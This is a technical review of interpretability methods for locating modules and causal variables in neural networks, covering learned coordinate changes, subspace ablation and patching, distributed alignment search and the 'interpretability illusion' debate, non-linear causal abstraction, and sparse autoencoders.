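Counting neurons can only find parts that line up with neurons. In the toy network that output a sum and a difference, the separable parts lay along the diagonals instead. Saha and colleagues argue that many trained networks are like this, and they search for a change of coordinates that lines the modules up with the new axes. Because the search can choose from so many coordinate changes, the main doubt about their results is whether the separation was already in the network or was created by the search.

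### Permutations, rotations and invertible maps

Saha and colleagues multiply a D-dimensional activation h by a D × D matrix Q and cut the result into three blocks:

z = Qh = [z_A, z_B, z_rest].

The block z_A should hold what the network needs for function A, z_B what it needs for function B, and z_rest everything else. The block sizes add up to D. To ablate function A, we set z_A to zero and multiply by the inverse of Q, which gives an activation in the original coordinates without that block's contribution.

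The three levels of modularity allow different kinds of matrix for Q. A permutation only reorders the coordinates, so each block is a set of neurons. An orthogonal matrix rotates the axes, so the blocks are subspaces at right angles to one another. A general invertible matrix can also stretch and shear the space, so the blocks can meet at other angles. Every permutation is orthogonal and every orthogonal matrix is invertible, so any separation possible with a narrower family is also possible with the wider ones.

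A rotation can't give A and B separate coordinates when their signals are not at right angles. Suppose A's signal runs along (1, 0) and B's along (0.6, 0.8), and an activation contains 2 units of A and 1 of B, which makes it (2.6, 0.8). Setting the second coordinate to zero leaves (2.6, 0), which looks like 2.6 units of A. The invertible matrix with rows (1, −0.75) and (0, 1.25) turns the activation into (2, 1), with one coordinate for each signal. Setting the second of these coordinates to zero and mapping back gives (2, 0), which is A's signal alone.

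An unrestricted invertible matrix could also stretch a barely detectable difference until it dominated a block. Saha and colleagues therefore penalise high condition numbers in the recurrent networks. The condition number is the ratio of the largest stretch to the smallest, and it equals 1 for a rotation. For vision and language models, they only require every stretch to be above zero, and some of the vision maps reached condition numbers of about 10,000.

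### How Saha and colleagues train Q

In the recurrent networks, each block has to be sufficient for its task. Saha and colleagues record activations during trials of both tasks, then train Q together with two linear readouts. One readout predicts the correct output of task A from z_A alone, and the other predicts the correct output of task B from z_B alone. They minimise

error on A from z_A + error on B from z_B + a penalty that depends on the family of Q.

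This sum doesn't require z_A to be free of information about B, so the objective doesn't directly require that an ablation harm only one task.

Pretrained vision and language models have no such task labels, so for them the team uses a contrastive objective. Take a picture of a harbour in the style of one painter. A second picture shows the same harbour in another style, and a third shows a different scene in the first style. The content block should place the first picture near the second, and the style block should place it near the third. For one picture and one block, the loss is

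−log( exp(s⁺/τ) / Σ exp(sⱼ/τ) ),

where s⁺ is the picture's similarity to its match within that block, the sⱼ are its similarities to pictures that don't match, and τ controls how heavily close non-matches count. Saha and colleagues minimise the sum of the losses for the two blocks.

Each loss acts on its own block of z, so the blocks are separate by construction, as they point out. The evidence has to come from tests of what each block contains or does, since it's no discovery that content and style end up in different blocks.

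### Ablating subspaces in recurrent networks

A recurrent network keeps one vector of activations and updates it at every time step. Saha and colleagues trained networks with 256 units on 11 tasks from a set that Guangyu Robert Yang and colleagues used in 2019. They focused on two tasks with no computation in common. In "Anti", the network receives one stimulus and must respond in the opposite direction. In "DM1", it receives two stimuli and must report the direction of the stronger one. They also trained ten networks on a task in which the network receives noisy evidence about motion and colour at the same time, and a signal indicating which of the two to report.

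For each pair of functions, they set one block to zero at every time step and measured accuracy on trials that they had not used to train Q. They summarise the result with a double dissociation index:

index = (smaller of the two intended losses) − (larger of the two side effects), or zero if this is negative.

For example, the intact motion and colour networks were right 87.2 per cent of the time on either kind of trial. Ablating the motion block lowered accuracy to 50.8 per cent on motion and 83.6 per cent on colour. Ablating the colour block lowered it to 55.8 per cent on colour and 84.6 per cent on motion. The intended losses are 0.364 and 0.314 and the side effects are 0.036 and 0.026, so the index is 0.314 − 0.036 = 0.278. The highest value we could expect here is only about 0.37, because a network that guesses is right half the time.

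For Anti and DM1, the results depend on the networks' activation function, the nonlinear step applied to each unit. Softplus is a smooth version of ReLU whose outputs are always positive and have no upper limit. Tanh's outputs lie between −1 and 1.

| How the blocks are chosen | Index, softplus network | Index, tanh network |
|---|---|---|
| Ranking units by how much they vary in each task | 0.59 | 0.00 |
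| Learned permutation | between 0.59 and 0.73 | 0.08 |
| Rotation | 0.73 | 0.37 |
| Invertible map | 0.70 | 0.47 |

Sets of units already separate the two tasks in the softplus network. The researchers found no such set in the tanh network, but a rotation separates the tasks there fairly well, and an invertible map does better.

Even rotation fails in the motion and colour networks, which also use tanh. The index stayed near zero for every block size from 2 to 50 dimensions, and only an invertible map gave a dissociation. Saha and colleagues also used regression to find the single direction that best predicted the strength of the motion evidence, and another for colour. The two directions were nearly perpendicular and accounted for about 77 and 76 per cent of the variance in the evidence. Deleting either one changed accuracy by less than half a percentage point, which a researcher using only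 a probe would not have discovered.

### What Yang and Driscoll had concluded

Yang's team had measured how much each unit's activity varied during each task and grouped units with similar profiles. Across 256 networks with different designs, the activation function had the largest effect on the number of groups. Most softplus and ReLU networks had more than five, while about 80 per cent of networks with tanh or a rectified version of it had two, the fewest the algorithm allowed. Yang's team said only that such networks tend not to develop clusters of units, though Saha and colleagues present this as a conclusion that tanh networks lack modular structure. Yang's team had also pointed out that linearly mixing the activity of a clustered network would hide the clusters without destroying the way its tasks are composed. The new results are useful because they show that this can happen, but they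 contradict little of the earlier work.

In *Flexible multitask computation in recurrent networks utilizes shared dynamical motifs*, Driscoll, Shenoy and Sussillo (2024) looked for modules in how the activity changes over time. They located fixed points, states where the activity stays the same if the input doesn't change. A ring of fixed points can store a direction, because the activity settles at one point on the ring and stays there. A network trained to respond either towards or away from a remembered stimulus used the same ring for both tasks. The researchers call such a reusable pattern a dynamical motif. When activations had to be positive, clusters of units implemented the motifs, and damaging a cluster impaired performance in a modular way. Networks nearly ten times larger also shared motifs, so a shortage of units doesn't explain the sharing.

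For Driscoll and colleagues, a module is a computation that several tasks share, whereas Saha and colleagues assign one block to each task. This difference explains why Saha and colleagues' search fails on related tasks. They tried to separate DM1 from a version with a delay between the stimuli, and from a version in which the network must ignore some of the stimuli. Even with the most favourable settings, the index was at most 0.05 in softplus networks and 0.002 in tanh networks. If two tasks share the computation that compares stimuli, damaging it harms both, even in a modular network. An index of zero therefore doesn't show that a network has no modules.

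It's still unclear why the activation function matters so much. Part of the reason may be that tanh is nearly linear for small inputs, and a linear function has no preferred axes. The sign of the activations may matter too. *Single-unit activations confer inductive biases for emergent circuit solutions to cognitive tasks* reports that networks with ReLU and sigmoid units, whose outputs are never negative, behave alike and differ from tanh networks. But rectified tanh is never negative either, and most of Yang's networks that used it had few clusters.

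### Content, style, syntax and meaning

In their abstract, Saha and colleagues write that content and style in vision models, and syntax and semantics in language models, dissociate "under subspace ablation". In their experiments on those models, however, they find an input's nearest neighbours within each block and count how many share the relevant property. In their discussion, they call it "a natural next step" to remove the content subspace and see whether the model can still recognise objects. Their causal evidence therefore comes only from the recurrent networks, and the vision and language results show what can be read from each block.

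The subspaces work well in tests that read information from them. The vision test set combines 100 scenes with 100 painting styles, so each picture has 99 others with the same scene and 99 with the same style. The style ratio in the table below compares how often a picture's 99 nearest neighbours share its style in the style block and in the content block. The content ratio is the equivalent measure for content. A ratio of 1 means no separation. Swin-Base is an image transformer.

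For language, the researchers trained Q on 3,900 pairs of paraphrases, plus sentences that another language model wrote in the same grammatical pattern but with different words. They tested it on 627 new sentences. In one test, each block had to pick out a single paraphrase from 70 sentences with matching grammar. In the other, it had to pick out a single grammatical match from 70 paraphrases. A score of 0.9 means the wrong block succeeded a tenth as often as the right one.

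| Transformation | Style ratio, Swin-Base | Content ratio, Swin-Base | Syntax score, GPT-2 XL | Semantics score, GPT-2 XL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Permutation | 1.1 | 1.0 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Rotation | 7.2 | 2.6 | 0.85 | 0.48 |
| Invertible map | 16.1 | 5.3 | 0.95 | 0.79 |

Rotations separate the properties clearly, while sets of single coordinates don't separate them at all. The further gain from invertible maps is harder to interpret. These maps can stretch a direction, which adds no information but changes which neighbours are nearest, so part of the gain may come from amplifying signals that are weak in the model.

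The brain-scan results fit the blocks' labels. The style block better predicted activity in early visual areas, while the content block better predicted activity in higher visual areas that process objects. In the language areas, the semantic block did better than the syntactic one, though the original, undivided activations did best.

Shared vocabulary could explain some of the separation in the language test. Saha and colleagues say that the semantic result isn't very surprising, because paraphrases often repeat words. They are more impressed by the syntactic result, since the grammatical matches rarely have the same word in the same position. But they average the activations over all the tokens in a sentence, so a shared word could help from any position. For instance, their examples about whales that breathe through blowholes when surfacing and birds that communicate through songs when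 nesting share "through" and "when". Running the same search on simple word counts would show how much of the separation depends on the language model.

### Does the search create the separation?

A rotation of 256 dimensions has 256 × 255 / 2 = 32,640 free parameters. Turning the axes within a block doesn't change what an ablation removes, so with two blocks of 15 dimensions, only about 7,000 of these parameters affect the result. The number is about 14,000 if Q can be any invertible map. With this many free parameters, perhaps we could find two "modules" in any network.

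Saha and colleagues first answer that they ablate on held-out trials. This shows that Q doesn't just fit chance patterns in the training trials, but the held-out trials run through the same network, so it doesn't show whether a similar search would succeed on almost any network. They also made success more likely by starting the search from units that already varied more in one task than in the other, and by checking a rough substitute for the dissociation index every 100 rounds and keeping the best version of Q so far.

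Their controls are a better answer. For each motion and colour network, they tried 100 random maps with the same amounts of stretching as the learned map but in random directions. The index averaged 0.0009 for the random maps, compared with 0.26 for the learned maps. When they repeated the search after shuffling the correct answers among trials, the index averaged 0.01. The failures to separate related tasks are also controls, and they make it less likely that the ablation just deletes the signal for which task to perform. Related tasks have different task signals too, so a search that relied on those signals should have separated them.

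The search doesn't succeed everywhere. In the vision model, shuffling the content and style labels brought the ratios back to about 1. The team also tried to separate the exact content of an image from its category, which is impossible in principle because the content determines the category. The search failed, with both blocks retrieving content about equally well. It also mostly failed on ResNets, an older family of image networks, even with the same pictures.

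But Saha and colleagues report no control on untrained networks, which is a serious gap for vision. A network with random weights still passes on a lot of information about edges and textures, so the same search might separate content from style there too. Shuffling the labels can't rule this out, because it breaks their link to a difference that exists in the pictures before any network processes them. If the search worked nearly as well on untrained networks or raw pixels, the separation would mostly reflect the images rather than what the model had learned.

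I would worry less about this for the recurrent networks, since an untrained network can't do the tasks and has no performance to lose. But motion and colour enter through separate inputs, so an ablation that blocked the motion evidence soon after it arrived would ruin motion decisions and spare colour decisions, even if one shared mechanism accumulated both kinds of evidence. The dissociation can't come from separate output directions, because both decisions use the same outputs.

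The recurrent results are therefore good evidence of functional modularity for some pairs of tasks, but they aren't evidence of structural modularity. The nonlinear step acts on units, and in the tanh network many units carry signals for both tasks, so the two blocks pass through the same units at every time step. The remainder also matters, since ablating it in the motion and colour networks lowered accuracy on both tasks from 87 to about 72 per cent.

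### A partition learned without labels

Huang and Hahn (2026), in *Decomposing Representation Space into Interpretable Subspaces with Unsupervised Learning*, avoid much of this problem by searching without specifying in advance what to separate. They use only the model's activations to look for a rotation that splits the whole space into subspaces as independent of one another as possible.

They start from the idea that many facts about a text exclude one another. If the previous word is "the", it can't also be "a". A model can store such alternatives in one small subspace, because no two of them are true at once. Facts that vary independently, such as the previous word and the topic, can occur in any combination, which favors storing them at right angles to each other.

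Neighbour distance minimisation rotates the activations, splits their coordinates into blocks, and measures how far each activation is from its nearest neighbour within each block. It then adjusts the rotation to make these distances small. Consider four activations, (0, 0), (3, 0), (0, 1) and (3, 1), which record two independent yes-or-no facts. On the standard axes, each activation shares its first coordinate with one other activation and its second coordinate with another, so all the distances are zero. Rotating the axes by 45 degrees puts each activation's nearest neighbour 0.71 away on both axes. Minimising the distances therefore selects the standard axes, which record each fact on its own axis.

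There is also a more general justification. The dependence among several blocks, called their total correlation, is

(sum of the entropies of the blocks) − (entropy of the whole activation),

where entropy measures how spread out a distribution is. Rotation doesn't change the entropy of the whole. Short distances between neighbours mean low entropy within a block, so reducing them reduces the dependence among blocks. The search begins with many small blocks of equal size. When two of them still share more information than a set threshold, the algorithm merges them and continues.

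Huang and Hahn first tested the method on toy models in which they knew the correct groups. The method recovered the groups exactly or nearly so, with a few errors in the larger models. They then applied it to GPT-2 small, where earlier researchers had worked out how the model does two tasks. In one, the model completes "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" with "Mary". In the other, it chooses an end year later than an event's start year. Huang and Hahn replaced each subspace's value, one subspace at a time, with its value from a changed prompt and checked whether the effect was concentrated in one subspace.

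The effect was sometimes concentrated almost entirely in one subspace. When they changed the information about the previous word, one subspace with 64 of the 768 dimensions shifted the model's preference between the names by 3.60 logits, while the next most effective subspace shifted it by 0.03. They measured this concentration with the Gini coefficient, which is 0 when all subspaces have equal effects and close to 1 when a single subspace has all the effect. Over five tests, the coefficient averaged 0.71 for their subspaces, compared with 0.21 for a random rotation, 0.38 for the better of two versions of principal component analysis, and 0.56 for subspaces built by clustering the features of a sparse autoencoder.

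The 0.71 is somewhat inflated, because Huang and Hahn chose the best of 24 settings using the same five tests. Other settings scored as low as 0.52, and collecting the activations from a different body of text gave at most 0.61. But even the lowest of these scores is far above that of a random rotation, so the partition captures something real about how GPT-2 arranges information.

They also examined what the subspaces contain by finding inputs that produce similar values in each. In the fifth layer, one subspace holds the position in the text, one the previous word, one the topic, and one whether a word has occurred before. Five others hold slightly different information about the most recent words, and two have no clear interpretation.

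Huang and Hahn came closest to testing for modules, using Qwen2.5-1.5B, a language model with 1,536-dimensional activations. They gave it prompts that contradicted its stored knowledge, such as a statement that Max Planck won the Nobel Prize in Literature, and asked it to name the field of his prize. Without patching, the model followed the prompt about 60 per cent of the time. When they patched a 256-dimensional subspace with its value from a prompt about an invented person, about whom the model had no stored knowledge, the model always followed the original prompt. Patching the same subspace from a prompt that broke only the link to the false statement had no effect. Patching a different, 64-dimensional subspace affected the model's use of the prompt but not its use of stored knowledge. Subspaces from random rotations typically affected both.

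This is a double dissociation between subspaces, and it is harder to dismiss than a separation the search was trained to produce, because the search used no information about either function. There is still some selection, since Huang and Hahn again tried several settings and reported the best. They also warn that nobody knows the full mechanism in this model, so the subspaces might carry supporting information, such as the person's name, rather than the knowledge itself.

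Variables can also be independent for reasons other than a division of labour within the network. A word's position and its identity are largely independent in ordinary text, and GPT-2 adds separate vectors for them at the input, so a method that looks for independent variables could find both in a network that had learned very little. Huang and Hahn describe their subspaces as similar to variables in a program, which seems right. A variable stores a value that several parts of a program can read and change. Huang and Hahn propose using the model's weights to trace which attention heads read from and write to each subspace. It would be evidence of structural modularity if mostly different heads used different subspaces, but neither rotation study has yet provided that evidence.

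## Swapping activations along a single direction

Huang and Hahn tested their subspaces by replacing the value of one subspace with its value from another prompt. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023) showed in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* that a swap along one direction can change the output as predicted even though the network doesn't use that direction in normal operation. A predicted change in the output therefore isn't enough to conclude that the network stores something in the subspace and uses it.

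### A swap that works for the wrong reason

Suppose a layer's activations are two numbers, (x1, x2), and the network's output is x2. The first number encodes a feature of the input, −1 for a singular noun and 1 for a plural one, but has no effect on the output. The second number is 0 for every input, so the output is always 0.

When we patch an activation h from another activation h* along a single direction v, the result is

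h + (v·h* − v·h) v.

Let h = (−1, 0), h* = (1, 0) and v = (1, 1)/√2, the diagonal. The coordinates of h and h* along v are −0.71 and 0.71, so we add 1.41 × (0.71, 0.71) = (1, 1) to h and get (0, 1). The output changes from 0 to 1. Patching the other way, from h into h*, gives (0, −1) and an output of −1. The output now follows the feature in both directions, as if the network stored grammatical number along the diagonal. But replacing h with the whole of h* gives (1, 0), and the output stays at 0.

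The x1 axis is causally disconnected, which means that no value on it can affect the output. The x2 axis is dormant, which means that its value doesn't differ between inputs, but an unusual value would change the output. Patching along either axis alone therefore has no effect. Patching along the diagonal takes the difference between the inputs' x1 values and adds half of it to x2. For a direction at angle α to the x1 axis, the fraction added is cos α × sin α, which is largest at 45 degrees, so a search for the most effective direction will tend to find an equal mixture of the two axes.

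In another description of the same network, the diagonal and the counter-diagonal both carry the feature, and their effects on the output always cancel. Patching only one of them breaks this cancellation. We can't determine from the algebra which description is better.

### Distributed alignment search

Atticus Geiger and colleagues introduced a method that learns such directions, distributed alignment search, in *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations* (2023). It works as follows:

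1. Write down a simple algorithm that might describe the network, with a named variable in the middle. For a task about two names, the variable could be whether the repeated name comes first or second.
2. Rotate the activation, z = Qh, and reserve k of the new coordinates for the variable.
3. Run the network on two inputs, copy the reserved coordinates from one run into the other, rotate back, and let the network finish.
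4. Work out what the algorithm would answer if its variable took the value from the other input. Adjust Q by gradient descent to make the network more likely to give that answer.
5. Repeat the swaps on new pairs of inputs. The share of swaps after which the network agrees with the algorithm is called interchange intervention accuracy.

Researchers can try several values of k, as in *Emergent Symbol-like Number Variables in Artificial Neural Networks* (2025), or learn k together with the rotation, as in *Interpretability at Scale* (2023). The leftover coordinates should hold only activity that doesn't affect the behaviour, which *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (2025) calls the "behavioral null-space".

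This method trains Q on the effect of a swap, whereas Saha and colleagues trained their rotations on the contents of each block. Training on the effect rules out copies of a variable that the model doesn't use, which can make a probe's results misleading. But it also favors any direction that changes the output when swapped, including a mixture of a disconnected direction and a dormant one.

The original experiments found perfect alignments for two variables: whether two inputs are equal and whether one word entails another. The entailment representation could be broken down into representations of the individual words, although the equality representation could not be broken down into its inputs in the same way. So a perfect score can have a simpler explanation, which is that the swap moves representations of the words and the network works out their relation later.

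### A direction for the order of two names

Makelov and colleagues looked for the illusion in GPT-2 Small, using the two-name task that Huang and Hahn also used, in which the model has to end a sentence with the name that has appeared only once. Kevin Wang and colleagues had traced how the model does this. At the last word, four attention heads in layers 7 and 8 write a signal indicating whether the repeated name came first or second. Heads in layers 9 to 11 use this signal to attend to the other name and copy it. The layer 8 MLP sits between these two groups of heads but contributes little.

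Makelov and colleagues used distributed alignment search to find one direction for the signal in the activations of that MLP's 3,072 neurons, and another in the residual stream after layer 8. They then patched between sentences that differed only in the order of the names, using names, objects and sentence templates that they had not used in the search. A successful patch makes the model favour the wrong name.

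In the table, "lead removed" is the average share of the right name's lead over the wrong name (in logits) that the patch removes. A value above 100 per cent means the wrong name usually has the higher logit.

| What they patched | Lead removed | Answers flipped |
|---|---|---|
| Whole MLP activation | −8% | 0.0% |
| Learned direction in the MLP | 46.7% | 4.2% |
| Connected part of that direction | 13.5% | 0.2% |
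| Disconnected part of that direction | 0% | 0.0% |
| Whole residual stream | 123.6% | 54.8% |
| Learned direction in the residual stream | 140.7% | 74.8% |
| Connected part of that direction | 127.5% | 63.1% |
| Disconnected part of that direction | 13.9% | 0.4% |

The MLP's writing matrix turns 3,072 numbers into 768, so at least 2,304 dimensions of the neuron space are disconnected, meaning they don't affect the MLP's output. In the residual stream, every direction can affect some later layer, so the researchers counted a direction as disconnected if it doesn't affect where the three main name-copying heads attend. This is an approximation, which may be why the disconnected part still has a small effect there.

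The MLP behaves much like the worked example. Swapping activations along the learned direction removes nearly half of the lead, while swapping the whole activation slightly strengthens the right answer. Removing the disconnected part of the direction eliminates most of the effect, although that part does nothing by itself. Using 100 dimensions instead of one didn't help. The effect was 62 per cent, and it fell to 17 per cent when the researchers patched the connected and disconnected parts as separate directions.

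In the most informative control, the researchers trained a direction on the activations of an MLP with random weights and added the effect of each swap to the real MLP's output. This removed even more of the lead than swapping along the direction in the trained MLP, so a successful swap in the trained MLP is little evidence of what it has learned.

This works because the residual stream already carries the name signal when it reaches the MLP, and even random reading weights pass that signal on to the neurons. There are four times as many neurons as stream dimensions, so some combination of neurons can write almost any vector back into the stream. Makelov and colleagues therefore expect misleading directions in most idle MLPs between two components that communicate through the stream. They demonstrated this for only two tasks, but the argument is general.

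The direction in the residual stream looks genuine. Swapping the whole stream also works, and removing the disconnected part reduces the effect only slightly. The direction has a cosine similarity of 0.78 with the direction to which the name-copying heads are most sensitive, compared with about 0.03 for random directions. The heads that Wang's team had identified were also the only ones whose output along this direction depended on the order of the names.

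### Moving the Eiffel Tower to Rome

In their second case, Makelov and colleagues patched facts in GPT-2 XL, a model with 1.5 billion parameters. For each of 40 pairs of facts, such as the locations of the Eiffel Tower and the Colosseum, they trained one direction in the neurons of an MLP. In many layers, swapping activations along that direction usually changed the model's answer to that of the other fact. Swapping the whole MLP activation had a negligible effect, as did swapping along only the connected part of the direction.

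ROME, a method for editing facts in language models, makes a small change to an MLP's writing matrix so that the model gives a new answer. Makelov and colleagues proved that for every swap along one direction, an edit of this kind produces the same MLP output at the patched word. An edit can therefore work by opening a dormant path, even in a layer that doesn't store the fact. This would explain why Hase and colleagues had found that editing also works in layers where the fact doesn't seem to be stored. It is a problem for anyone who uses successful edits to find out where a model stores its knowledge, though not for someone who only wants to change the answer.

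### The reply from the method's developers

In *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024) accept most of the algebra but reject the word "illusion". Activations vary in whatever directions the inputs drive them, and there is no reason for these to exclude the directions that later weights ignore. A real representation can therefore have a large disconnected part. They regard such cases as facts about the network's geometry and think a well-supported example would be interesting evidence of latent causal structure.

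Wu and colleagues argue that the test for illusions can reject a genuine direction, using a toy network from the original paper. Its hidden layer is (x, 0, x), and its output is twice the second number plus the third, which equals x. The third axis carries the signal, so patching it from x = 5 into x = 1 changes the output from 1 to 5. The connected part of that axis is (0, 0.4, 0.2). They calculate that patching along this part raises the output only to 1.8, a fifth of the full effect.

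The calculation uses the connected part at its reduced length of 0.45, but the patching formula needs a vector of length one. When the vector is rescaled to that length, the patch adds (0, 1.6, 0.8) and the output is 5, so the genuine direction passes. (Wu and colleagues mention rescaling in a footnote and say that it would increase the loss, which appears to be a mistake.) However, a network with a single output has only one connected direction, so the misleading mixture (1, 1, 0)/√2 passes too, and the toy network can't be used to tell whether the test is a good one.

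Wu and colleagues' objections to the experiments are stronger. The MLP direction flipped only 4.2 per cent of answers in a model that gets about 92 per cent right, and they read this as a failure to find any structure. Their earlier work on a larger model had found accuracies of around 85 per cent. They also note that "lead removed" can exaggerate tiny effects. If a patch lowers the right name's probability from 0.505 to 0.5025, it removes half the lead without changing any answer. Makelov and colleagues answer that several heads write the name signal, so nobody should expect one component to flip the answer alone. That's a fair defence here, because the model starts with odds of about 30 to 1 for the right name.

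Wu and colleagues also object that each direction in the factual experiment was trained and tested on the same single pair of facts. Such a direction may only force one particular answer, and it would probably fail on other facts. This objection seems right, so the name task is the better evidence.

Geiger co-wrote both the reply and the conference version of the original paper, and the two positions have moved closer together. In that version, Makelov, Lange and colleagues (2024) say the effect seems strongest when the search overfits to a small dataset. They advise researchers to run such searches at bottlenecks such as the residual stream, and to support a successful swap with evidence about what the direction does inside the model. Searching at a bottleneck is not enough by itself, because the toy network's hidden layer is a bottleneck and the misleading mixture works there.

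Both sides agree that the MLP direction is a poor explanation of how GPT-2 does the task, but they disagree about what to call a direction that affects the output only when someone patches it. Makelov and colleagues admit that nobody has a settled definition of the true explanation, and that the MLP could in principle contain two signals that cancel. They think this unlikely, because the same pair of signals would have to exist in nearly every idle MLP along the path. The random-weight control supports their view, and Wu and colleagues don't address it. "Dormant" is the better description if it is meant to describe what the network does in normal operation.

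### When the map can be arbitrarily complex

Distributed alignment search only rotates activations, but the theory behind it, causal abstraction, allows much more. A network counts as implementing an algorithm if some map from its activations to the algorithm's variables makes interventions on the two agree. The definition doesn't require the map to be linear. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, proved that if the map can be any invertible function, a network that solves a task can be matched with any algorithm for that task. The theorem covers swaps between values that actual inputs produce, and it rests on five assumptions:

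- The possible inputs are countable, as strings of text are.
- Different inputs always produce different activations, in every layer.
- In every layer, some activation leads to each possible output.
- The network has enough layers and neurons to lay out the algorithm's steps in order.
- The network solves the task.

The second and third assumptions suggest why the result holds. If every input leaves a distinct activation, a complex enough map can identify the input and assign the variable the value the algorithm gives it. If every output is reachable, the map can turn a swapped value into an activation that produces the required answer. The map then performs the computation that we wanted to attribute to the network. Most of the assumptions are mild for language models. Sutter and colleagues also prove that the second assumption almost surely holds for transformers with random weights, if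 we ignore numerical rounding.

The theorem guarantees that a suitable map exists, but not that anyone can find it from limited data. Sutter and colleagues describe the map in the proof as a form of extreme overfitting. They therefore ran experiments with maps made of invertible neural networks and scored them on held-out examples.

In one task, a small network receives four vectors and must judge whether "the first two are equal" and "the last two are equal" have the same truth value. The match to the natural algorithm got much worse in the third layer with rotations, as Geiger's team had found. It was nearly perfect in every layer with the more complex maps, so the apparent location of the variables depended on the choice of map. The most complex maps gave a match of over 80 per cent on an untrained network. But for an algorithm that copies the first vector and computes the answer from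 the copy, the match stayed at about 50 per cent with every kind of map, which Sutter and colleagues attribute to the maps' limited capacity.

They also tested the task with two names on Pythia language models with 31 to 410 million parameters. Only the models with 160 and 410 million parameters learned the task, but the complex maps gave perfect scores for models of every size before training, when the weights were still random. The theorem doesn't cover these untrained models because they can't do the task, so this is separate evidence that a flexible map can itself supply the algorithm. Rotations were a much better test because their scores rose roughly in step with the model's ability and came close to perfect only in the fully trained 410-million-parameter model.

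A natural response is to allow only linear maps. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (2025) partly supports this, reporting no known case of a pretrained large language model that represents a causal variable non-linearly. It also gives a clear counterexample in small recurrent networks, which learned non-linear "onion" representations when trained to repeat sequences. The lack of examples in language models is weak evidence because researchers have mostly searched them with linear tools, and Sutter and colleagues cite studies that found some concepts encoded non-linearly. In the dilemma they describe, linear maps may miss such variables, unrestricted maps find variables everywhere, and there is no principled way to decide how much complexity to allow. Researchers who study probes met the same problem and never fully solved it.

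Linearity is not sufficient either, since a linear search produced the misleading MLP direction. A good match also doesn't single out one algorithm. Sutter and colleagues cite *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (2025) as showing that many algorithms can fit the same network. Wu and colleagues also accept this, and say that causal abstraction can't establish that a network and an algorithm have the same structure.

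### From a successful swap to a separate part

If a swap works on new inputs, changing the activation along this direction changes the model's behaviour predictably. To conclude that the network normally uses a variable there, we also need evidence about how the signal normally travels through it. Earlier components should produce different values along the direction for different inputs, and later components should respond to those values. Swapping the whole component's activation should shift the output the same way, and the effect should remain when the disconnected part of the direction is removed. The same search should also fail to find a working direction when the layer has random weights. The name direction in GPT-2's residual stream passes the other tests, but Makelov and colleagues report the random-weights test only for the MLP.

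Even this variable is more like a message between components than a separate component. It takes up one direction in a 768-dimensional stream that every component shares. When Wu and colleagues looked for it in the output of single heads in layer 8, every head scored 0 per cent, and the two most important heads together scored less than 20 per cent. The attention layer's full output scored 48 per cent, so many heads seem to build the signal together. Neither team tested what else those heads do, or whether other abilities survive the swap.

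Supporting a claim of separate modules also requires a double dissociation, like the one Huang and Hahn found between stored knowledge and information in the prompt. Their search is less prone to the illusion because it never used the model's outputs, so it was not rewarded for combining a disconnected direction with a dormant one.

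## Features found by sparse autoencoders

The methods described so far search for a few directions or subspaces, while a sparse autoencoder (SAE) learns thousands of directions at once and needs no labels or tasks. Researchers turned to SAEs because single neurons often respond to several unrelated things. According to the superposition hypothesis, a network represents more features than it has dimensions, with a separate direction for each feature and only a few features active at a time. If this is right, an SAE might recover the features by rewriting each activation as a sum of a few directions.

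### Encoder, decoder and loss

An SAE is a small network that learns to copy another network's activations through a hidden layer, which usually has many more units than the activation has numbers. The encoder turns an activation h into a long list of numbers z, and the decoder turns z back into an approximation ĥ:

z = σ(Eh + b)

ĥ = Dz + c

Here E and D are learned matrices, b and c are learned offsets, and σ is a nonlinear step such as ReLU. Each column of D is a direction, usually of length one, and the matching number in z is the amount of that direction in the sum. Researchers call each unit of the hidden layer, with its direction, a feature or latent. Training minimises

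‖h − ĥ‖² + λ × (sum of the numbers in z).

The first term is the reconstruction error. The second penalises descriptions that use many features, and λ sets how much error to accept for a sparser description. A popular variant, the TopK SAE, keeps only the k largest numbers in z instead of penalising their sum.

The features an SAE learns depend on the penalty and the size of the dictionary. Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025) show this with an example in *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*. Suppose a network represents three colours and three shapes. An SAE with six features can learn one for each colour and one for each shape, and describe a blue square as blue plus square. An SAE with nine features can learn one for each combination, so a blue square needs only one feature. If blue and square are perpendicular and the activation contains one unit of each, the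 numbers in z add up to 2 in the first SAE and 1.41 in the second. The penalty therefore favours the combinations when the dictionary is large enough to include them, even though the network hasn't changed.

Sometimes two descriptions of an activation have the same loss. For example, a dictionary could contain four directions in three dimensions: (0.6, 0, 0.8), (−0.6, 0, 0.8), (0, 0.6, 0.8) and (0, −0.6, 0.8). The activation (0, 0, 1.6) is the sum of the first two and also the sum of the last two. Both descriptions are exact and use two features, with coefficients that sum to 2. If the first pair stood for "French" and "legal" and the second for "German" and "medical", we would have two quite different accounts of the same activation.

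Other activations may favor one decomposition, for instance if the first direction often occurs alone and the third never does. Song, Muhamed and colleagues (2025) use a theorem in *Position* to argue that SAEs can find a unique dictionary. The theorem requires that no two different combinations of k features produce the same activation, a condition that fails in the example above for k = 2. If the data also contain enough different combinations, any two such dictionaries that reconstruct the data exactly with k features per activation must have the same directions, apart from their order and scale.

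The theorem's conditions are hard to meet. It uses a set of 940,800 activations even for 16 directions with three active at a time, and it assumes exact reconstruction, which real SAEs never achieve. But these conditions are sufficient but not necessary. In a simulation with the same numbers of total and active directions and 50,000 activations, the directions found by TopK SAEs had an average similarity of 0.97 to the true ones, compared with 0.63 for SAEs with the standard penalty.

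### Variables of the network or a summary of its activations

On a realist view, SAE features are the variables the network itself computes with. Bricken and colleagues conjectured that a large enough dictionary might yield a set of "true features". The best support for this view comes from interventions. In steering, researchers raise or lower a feature and check whether the output changes to match its label. In circuit tracing, they track how features in earlier layers affect later ones and the output. Leask and colleagues list several successes of this kind, including a reconstruction of the circuit for the two-name task in GPT-2.

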